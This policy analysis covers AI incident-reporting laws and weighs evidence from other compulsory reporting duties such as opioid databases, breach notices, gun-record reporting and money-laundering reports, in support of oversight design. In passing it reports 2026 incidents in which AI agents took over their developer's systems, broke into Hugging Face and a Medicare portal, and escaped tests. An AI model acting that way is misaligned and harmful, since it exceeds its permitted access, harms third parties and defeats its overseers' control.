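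The leading proposal in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new incident reporting duties on AI developers. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves her version's chances in the House, but Trump could still veto it.

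A federal law could replace state filings without cancelling the state laws. California and Illinois both let a developer comply by following a federal rule that the state has recognised as at least as strict as its own. Illinois would recognise a federal rule only if the rule also required independent audits.

### What GovAI would change

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, observes that the public learned about the incidents of 2026 from researchers, victims, government testers and the AI companies themselves, even though several places already had reporting laws. Kara's brief makes seven recommendations to the American states and the EU:

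1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell which developer's agent did something. Hugging Face could see what its attacker was doing but not who was running it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep. Anthropic found its April incident in July only because the records still existed.
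6. Test safe harbours, so that companies have less to lose from reporting early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

In California, requiring reports on tests and internal use would change little by itself. The state's reporting form must already record whether an incident involved internal use, and the break-in fell below the reporting threshold mainly because it did too little harm. The bigger gap is that developers don't have to report near misses.

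The case for independent investigations is also strong. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited researchers from METR and Redwood to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warning signs from May. A public investigator could insist on seeing the earlier records.

OpenAI has proposed a smaller change. In August it called for California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, but probably not the 17,000 posts on the German wiki. It also would not cover agents taking over OpenAI's own systems, which happened before the attack on Hugging Face and would have been the more useful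 warning.

### The case against broader duties

The technology industry's main objection is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and it covers state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for judging what incident reporting would cost. If a developer filed 100 near-miss reports a year and each took 20 hours, the work would occupy about one employee. Independent investigations would cost far more, which is a good reason to limit them to serious cases.

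The complaint about overlapping rules is more reasonable. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group, warns that states could adopt different definitions and leave developers unsure what applies to them. The three states so far use nearly the same definition of an incident, which means a developer could generally send one short statement to all of them within 72 hours. This will become harder if other states write their own definitions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a state bill that would require AI companies to report incidents. He opposes a federal proposal to block state laws for three years, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

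The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also worries about short deadlines. If a report has to explain the cause of an incident, a company with three days to write it will either guess or struggle to comply. Illinois largely avoids this problem by requiring only a few lines at first. The concern would apply more strongly to the repair plans that GovAI recommends, so those should have a later deadline.

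Reports can also help attackers. An account of how an agent escaped from a test may describe a flaw that other companies haven't repaired, so an office that collects such accounts would attract hackers for the same reason as GOLD EAGLE. Exempting the reports from public records laws doesn't stop hackers from stealing them. Developers could leave the technical details out of the first notice and let investigators read them on the company's premises. That would protect the details better but make it harder for the government to warn others in time.

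The most serious objection is that companies may search less for incidents they would have to report. California's deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that never searches its records never has to file. Suppose that searching old test runs costs $5 million and turns up ten incidents, and that fixing the cause of each saves the company $1.5 million. The company saves $15 million in total, for a net gain of $10 million. If it must also report each incident, at a cost of $2 million in legal fees and bad publicity, reporting costs $20 million and the net gain becomes a $10 million loss.

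These figures are invented to illustrate a real incentive. A safe harbour that cut the cost of each report to $500,000 would make the search worthwhile again, with a gain of $5 million. The monitoring that OpenAI proposes would also help, by making the company search whether or not searching was profitable. GovAI's rule on keeping data would let an investigator check later what the company had missed.

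## When does compulsory sharing change outcomes?

California's duty to report AI incidents began in January 2026, too recently for anybody to measure whether it prevents harm. Other fields have had similar duties for much longer. In many American states, doctors must check a patient's earlier prescriptions before prescribing opioids, companies must tell customers about stolen data, and banks must report suspicious payments. Researchers have studied the effects of some of these duties, and the strongest evidence comes from the doctors' duty, which falls on the person who receives the information rather than the sender.

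### A database that doctors had to open

A patient addicted to opioid painkillers can get prescriptions from five doctors if none of them knows about the others. American states therefore set up databases where doctors can see the opioid prescriptions a patient has filled in that state. By the end of 2013, every state except Missouri had passed a law creating one.

Few doctors checked state prescription databases when doing so was voluntary. Buchmueller and Carey (2017) report in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* that fewer than one in ten Florida doctors had created a login a year after the state's database opened. Rhode Island officials estimated that doctors checked the database for only 10% of prescriptions. Some states then made checking compulsory. When New York did so in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than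 40,000.

Buchmueller and Carey used insurance records from Medicare, the American public scheme for older and disabled people, to test whether the searches changed anything. Their random sample covered about 950,000 people in each half-year from 2007 to 2013. They compared changes in ten states that introduced a duty to check the database with changes in other states, much as Edwards did when he studied therapists' duty to warn. They also looked separately at 17 states that created a database but did not require doctors to check it.

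| Share of patients who | After a database that doctors could ignore | After a duty to check |
|---|---|---|
| Got opioids from five or more prescribers in half a year | No clear change | Fell 8% |
| Used five or more pharmacies for them | Rose | Fell 16% |
| Had overlapping prescriptions for the same opioid | No clear change | Fell 6% |
| Suffered opioid poisoning | No clear change | No clear change |

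The falls are small in absolute terms because this behaviour was already rare. About 23 in every 1,000 opioid users had five or more prescribers, so a fall of 8% leaves about 21.

The duty probably caused the change. The use of antidepressants and cholesterol drugs didn't change, so a general shift in prescribing doesn't explain the result. Leaving out any one of the ten states also made little difference. But the number of patients using many pharmacies may have begun to fall before the duties took effect, perhaps because doctors were preparing for them. Insurance records also don't include pills that patients bought with cash or on the street.

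The ten laws differed in how much they left to the doctor's judgement. In Nevada, Delaware and Ohio, doctors had to check only if they had reason to suspect the patient. Kentucky, New York and three other states required a check whether or not the doctor was suspicious. These broader laws led to larger reductions in the quantities of opioids that patients obtained, though the differences were not always statistically clear. Ukert and Polsky (2023) studied working-age patients with private insurance and found that only the broadest duties reduced prescribing after emergency visits.

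A duty to check the database only when suspicious might achieve less because doctors who already distrust a patient have the least to learn from it, and doctors whom the patient has fooled see no reason to check. The 9/11 Commission described the same problem among officials who held useful information that nobody thought to ask for.

### Information or inconvenience?

Doctors may have prescribed fewer opioids because of what they read in the database, or because logging in was a nuisance. *Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2022) separated the two explanations using emergency visits in Kentucky. Emergency patients generally can't choose their doctor, so people looking for opioids could not easily seek out a lenient one.

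A patient who has filled no opioid prescription in the past six months has nothing on record that should worry a doctor. If doctors prescribe less to such patients once they are required to check prescription records, the likely reason is the inconvenience of checking. Alpert and colleagues used the fall in prescribing to this group to estimate the effect of inconvenience, and attributed any further fall among other patients to the information in the records. They estimated that inconvenience explained 69% of the total fall and information 31%. This assumes that logging in deters doctors equally for both groups when the patients have the same kind of complaint.

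The inconvenience of logging in did some good. Doctors kept prescribing opioids to new patients with broken bones but prescribed fewer for conditions such as lower back pain, for which opioids are usually a poor treatment. They apparently bothered to log in when they thought the patient needed the drug.

This is a reason to expect less from other kinds of sharing than the prescription figures suggest. Kentucky's duty made the risky act, writing an opioid prescription, less convenient, whereas a law that requires AI developers to report incidents makes it less convenient to give a warning. Filling in a long form doesn't make a dangerous test any harder to run, and it may discourage a company from calling something an incident. Alpert and colleagues estimate that less than a third of Kentucky's success came from information, which is the part a reporting law might reproduce.

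### Fewer prescriptions, more heroin

Buchmueller and Carey found no clear fall in opioid poisonings, even though poisonings were much more common among patients who used many doctors. Poisonings are rare, affecting about 2 in every 1,000 opioid users in half a year, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Alpert and colleagues cite several other studies that found fewer overdose deaths where doctors had to check.

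Buchmueller and Carey found signs that some patients got around the duty by going to doctors in neighbouring states, who could not see the home state's records. *Electronic prescription monitoring and the opioid epidemic* (Kc, Kim and Liu, 2022) found that opioid prescriptions fell by 6.1% after states made checking compulsory, but that the duty also drove existing users towards heroin and other more lethal drugs.

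The most detailed figures on this come from *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic* (Balestra, Liebert and colleagues, 2021), which studied the introduction of prescription databases, whether or not doctors had to use them. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022), 13% fewer patients received opioid prescriptions after a database opened, but the share of people who reported using heroin rose by 8%. Balestra and colleagues estimate that one in six people who lost access to prescription opioids started taking heroin. Deaths from common prescription opioids fell by 7%, but a rise in deaths from heroin and fentanyl offset the entire reduction.

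That 13% fall is hard to reconcile with Buchmueller and Carey's finding that a database achieves nothing if doctors can ignore it. The two studies cover different patients, since one used private insurance records and the other Medicare. Balestra and colleagues also looked at a longer period, and some states added a duty to check years after their database opened, so that duty may explain part of the fall. The rise in heroin deaths is also uncertain, because fentanyl reached different parts of the country at different times and a comparison between states can't completely separate its arrival from the effect of a database.

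Even so, these studies show the risk of judging a duty by the behaviour it changes most directly. The doctors received accurate information and acted on it, but all they could do with a suspicious record was refuse a prescription. The share of people seeking treatment for addiction did not change. Counting only prescriptions would have made the databases look like a success, and counting the accounts an AI company closes could mislead in the same way if nobody checks where the users went next.

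### Telling customers about stolen data

By about 2022 every American state required companies to tell people when a breach might have exposed their personal information. These notices can reduce harm by letting customers know to cancel a card or watch their accounts. Companies may also spend more on security to avoid the embarrassment of sending them.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) tested the effect of these laws using data from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The researchers could compare states because they adopted their laws in different years. *Data Breach Notification Laws* (Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, 2016) reports the result as an average fall of 6.1% in identity theft from 2002 to 2009.

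One would expect a small effect. Romanosky and colleagues estimated that no more than 35% of known identity thefts came from corporate data breaches, and a letter about a breach can't help someone whose wallet was stolen. Many people who get a letter do nothing. If a tenth of recipients cancel their cards, the letters can't prevent more than about a tenth of the card fraud from that breach, however quickly the company sends them.

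The estimate also tripled when researchers added two years of data. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, describes an earlier version of the same study, with data up to 2007, which found a fall of only 2%. The later estimate may be more accurate, since many of the laws were new in 2007, but a result that changed this much could easily change again. A 2024 paper, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, considers it "far from settled" whether these laws work.

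Breach notification laws vary, so an average over all of them could hide a few that work well and many that do nothing. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, criticises legal scholars for treating the laws as if they only informed consumers. Some also require companies to notify a regulator, some let customers sue, and they differ in how likely harm must be before a company has to tell anybody.

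Sanctions may explain some of the difference. *Fool Me Twice?* (2019) analysed breaches recorded between 2005 and 2016 and found that policies that made a breach more expensive for a firm reduced its later breaches by up to 50%, depending on the policy. The firms may have improved their security, or they may have become better at hiding breaches, which might then never enter the records.

That second possibility is plausible. A Delft University of Technology study, *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws*, calculated that fewer than 0.05% of American companies had notified anybody of a breach over eight years. In a British survey, 88% of companies had experienced data theft in 2009 alone. The two figures are not properly comparable, because the American records were incomplete, the surveyed companies may not have been typical, and some firms had not noticed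 their breaches. But these problems would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap. The Delft study concluded that fear for their reputation is a major reason companies don't comply, and that enforced sanctions make them do so.

### Six chances to tell the FBI

On November 5, 2017, Devin Kelley shot and killed 26 people and wounded 22 at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. He had bought a gun from a licensed dealer, although an assault conviction from his time in the Air Force barred him from owning one. Dealers must check buyers against FBI records, but the check did not reveal the conviction because the Air Force had never reported it to the FBI.

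Military policy required the Air Force to send Kelley's fingerprints four times between June 2011 and his conviction in November 2012, according to Axios' *Report shows Air Force failed to flag Texas church shooter to FBI* (2018). The Air Force failed each time, and it also failed twice to send a final disposition report, the form that records how a case ended. In *Report of Investigation into the United States Air Force's Failure to Submit* (2018), the Pentagon's inspector general found "no valid reason" for these failures.

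Six separate lapses would be an extraordinary coincidence in an office that usually did its job. If staff sent each record 90% of the time, and each lapse had nothing to do with the others, the chance of missing all six would be

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. It is much more likely that the lapses had a common cause, such as staff who did not know about the requirement or supervisors who never checked.

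Most of the obstacles that stop other warnings were absent here. A court had convicted Kelley, so the case clearly met the threshold for sharing. No lawyer had to approve the release, no rival stood to gain from the information, and the FBI already had a system that would have passed it to the dealer. The sender did not submit the record, although the rules required it, and the FBI could not ask for a record it didn't know existed. If the record had arrived, the dealer would have had to refuse the sale. Kelley might still have found a private seller who did not run a check, so the refusal might not have prevented the shooting.

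A month after the attack, the DoD Inspector General recommended that the armed forces review how they submitted criminal records and have their own inspectors pay special attention to the subject. In March 2018 Congress passed the Fix NICS Act, which required federal agencies to certify twice a year whether they were sending the FBI's background check system (NICS) the records it needed.

Reporting was much better in 2019, at least for crimes that bar a person from owning a gun. The armed forces had sent every required record for those crimes but still had gaps in reporting some other offenders, according to Air Force Times' *inspector general finds services not reporting all sex offenders other violent criminals* (2020).

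The same organisations handled both kinds of record in the same year and had a duty to send both, yet compliance was perfect only for the kind that had caused a scandal and that Congress had singled out. This suggests that scrutiny mattered more than the duty itself. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the 2018 law, because the shooting, the publicity and the inspector general's visits also encouraged compliance. Compliance may also fall once the intense attention of that year fades.

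### When higher fines make reports less useful

Heavy penalties for failing to report could discourage silence like the Air Force's, but they could also lead to too many reports. Banks must report payments that look like money laundering, and the authorities can fine them if they miss one. The economist Előd Takáts argues in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that such fines can be too high. A bank that fears a fine also reports payments it doesn't find very suspicious, and the useful reports get lost among them.

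The argument depends on how a bank decides what to report. Reporting a payment takes staff time, while not reporting it leads to a fine only if the payment turns out to be laundering. The bank therefore reports whenever the chance of laundering, multiplied by the fine, is greater than the cost of a report. Raising the fine leads the bank to also report payments that are less likely to be laundering.

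In an invented example, each report costs a bank $100. The bank has 100 payments that each have a 50% chance of being laundering, 1,000 with a 5% chance and 10,000 with a 0.2% chance. The authorities have time to investigate 200 reports and cannot tell the reports apart.

| Fine for a missed case | Bank reports payments with a chance above | Reports | Real cases among the reports | Real cases investigators find |
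|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (it reports nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 100 | About 18 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 11,100 | 120 | About 2 |

Under the highest fine, the bank reports the most real cases, but investigators catch almost none of them. They would catch more if the bank marked its 100 most suspicious payments, but reporting a payment is enough to protect the bank from a fine, so it has little reason to spend money on ranking. Charging the bank for each report would also help. With a $900 fee, each report would cost the bank $1,000 in total, so a $10,000 fine would produce the same 100 reports as a $1,000 fine without the fee.

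Evidence from several countries partly fits the theory. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, studied what happened when the United States and European countries stopped giving banks fixed rules about what to report and asked them to judge the risk themselves. Governments had hoped for fewer reports, but most received more, of lower quality, because banks feared punishment for leaving something out. The Netherlands was an exception. However, national totals can also change for other reasons, such as a change in the amount of money laundering.

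Stronger evidence from Italy points the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential data on inspections and on the reports that banks filed before and after them. Inspected banks went on to file more reports than they otherwise would have, especially if the authorities then intervened. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

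The two findings are compatible. In the table, introducing a small fine raises the number of cases investigators find from none to 50, and only further increases in the fine do harm. Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspectors came. An inspector can also examine how a bank chooses what to report, whereas a fine for missed cases punishes only one kind of mistake.

AI developers in California are probably in the position of banks that face a small fine. They may prefer to risk the maximum fine of $1 million per violation rather than face the embarrassment of reporting. Failure to report is therefore a bigger worry there than a flood of trivial reports, but that could change if legislators respond to the next incident by multiplying the fine.

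### Punishing silence without punishing ignorance

Authorities can fine a firm for hiding an incident only if they find out about it, usually by inspecting the firm's records. Laube and Böhme (2016) built a mathematical model of firms that must report security breaches to an authority. In their model, auditors can discover that a firm failed to report a breach, but can't tell whether the firm hid it or never noticed it. Even with optimistic assumptions about how much the reports help, Laube and Böhme found that it may be difficult to set a penalty at which the law does more good than harm.

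A simplified version shows where the difficulty comes from. Say that reporting a breach costs a firm $1 million in lost business, and that there is a 10% chance that auditors will find a breach that the firm has not reported. The firm will report only if hiding the breach costs more on average, so the penalty must exceed $10 million, because

10% × $10 million = $1 million.

An honest firm that has overlooked a breach faces the same 10% chance of the same penalty, so it loses $1 million on average for not reporting something it didn't know about.

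More frequent audits do not solve this. If the chance of discovery rises to 50%, the penalty can fall to $2 million, but the honest firm still loses $1 million on average. Any mix of audits and penalties strong enough to make the dishonest firm report costs the ignorant firm at least as much, on average, as reporting would have.

The first of two solutions is to make reporting cheaper. If confidential treatment reduced the cost of a report from $1 million to $200,000, a penalty just above $2 million would be enough at the original 10% chance of discovery, and the honest firm's average loss would fall to about $200,000. Legal protection for those who report therefore has a different role in a compulsory scheme than in a voluntary one such as NASA's for pilots, because it also allows the authorities to enforce the law with smaller penalties.

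The other way is to improve the evidence about what a firm knew. If regulators punish only firms that provably knew about a breach, firms have a reason not to look for one. Regulators can more easily tell whether a firm knew if it has to keep logs and internal messages, and if employees can safely report that managers ignored an alert. For example, OpenAI's records of the alert on June 27, 2026 would have shown an investigator that its staff had noticed the agents' activity.

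*Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), an earlier model by the same researchers, suggests that a duty to report can also lead firms to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. Some kinds of strict enforcement can shift money back towards prevention. For AI developers, some extra spending on detection would be welcome, since Anthropic found its three break-ins only when it searched its old records.

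Neither model has been tested against real firms, but they show that a reporting law can fail even if every company responds sensibly to it.

### The American rule for essential services

The United States is about to try compulsory reporting on a very large scale. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) sets deadlines of 72 hours for reporting cyber incidents and 24 hours for reporting ransom payments. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, sent its final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. The review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026), so the duties were not yet in force. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected start.

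If the final rule resembles the draft, a water utility that it covers would have 72 hours to report an attack that stops its pumps, starting when staff reasonably believe that an intruder is responsible. If the utility pays a ransom, it would have 24 hours from the payment to report it. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) adds that the draft requires a report of the payment even if the attack was too minor to require one.

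An incident must be "substantial" to count, and deciding this will take some judgement because it depends on things like how much data the intruder reached and how badly the attack disrupted operations. Most small businesses would be exempt, though certain kinds of operator would still have to report. The exemption keeps the number of reports down but could leave out some of the small organisations that attackers find easiest to break into.

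The draft does address some of the problems with the older duties. CISA could subpoena information and go to court if a company refused to provide it. Companies would have to keep records of a reported incident for two years, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, though that does little to expose a company that never files a report. A company that has already reported to another federal agency could avoid reporting again to CISA if the two agencies have an agreement to share.

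How the agency uses the reports will matter at least as much. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three purposes: sending help to victims, spotting trends across industries, and giving others the information to protect themselves. The third would mean using a report about one utility's pumps to warn other utilities. That takes analysts, and the agency's staff has been shrinking. If each of the roughly 316,000 organisations covered by the draft had one reportable incident every 20 years, an invented rate, the agency would receive about 43 reports a day.

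The delay gives CISA a rare chance to measure voluntary reporting before reporting becomes compulsory. It already accepts voluntary reports, and in November it published a more detailed form for them. If it now records how many reports arrive, how many lead to a warning and how long each warning takes, anyone will later be able to see what the duty added.

### Which conditions have evidence behind them?

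No study has varied all the features of a reporting law and measured the harm that followed. Together, the cases support five conditions, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Condition | Main support | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A clear threshold | Duties to check every patient changed prescribing more than duties that relied on suspicion | Comparisons between states, with some differences too small to be sure of |
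| Checks on compliance | Inspections of Italian banks; the armed forces' records after 2017 | Causal for the banks, a single case for the armed forces |
| A recipient who must look and can act | Prescription databases | Causal for the duty to look, weaker for the power to act |
| Protection for candour | Laube and Böhme's model; pilots' reports to NASA | Theory and one voluntary scheme |
| Feedback to senders | Rocha's unanswered e-mail during Columbia's flight; Italian inspections with follow-up | Single cases and indirect evidence |

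The duty to look has the best support, but AI reporting laws make little use of it. When one developer reports an incident, the others don't have to search their own systems for the same problem. A law could require them to do so within a set time, such as a week. If one company reported that its agents had escaped through a particular kind of software, every other large developer would then have to check whether its own agents had done the same. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily after OpenAI's announcement in July 2026.

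The state laws that left the least to doctors' judgement also covered the most patients and drugs, so their greater effect may have come from their breadth rather than from their clear thresholds. A clear threshold can also miss important cases, as California's casualty threshold did with OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

Some of the conditions can conflict. Inspections bring in more reports, which helps only if somebody has time to read them. Protecting companies that report incidents encourages them to come forward, but if the protection also covers the conduct they report, it may give them less reason to prevent the next incident. NASA's reporting scheme for pilots addresses this by limiting its waiver of penalties to inadvertent violations. AI laws could similarly distinguish a company that reports a break-in promptly from one whose managers had known about the danger for weeks.

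The evidence is weakest for feedback, although it would be the easiest condition to test. An authority could tell a random half of the organisations that file reports, in detail, what it did with their information, and send the rest only an acknowledgement. After a year it could compare how often each half reported again and how many of the new reports were useful.
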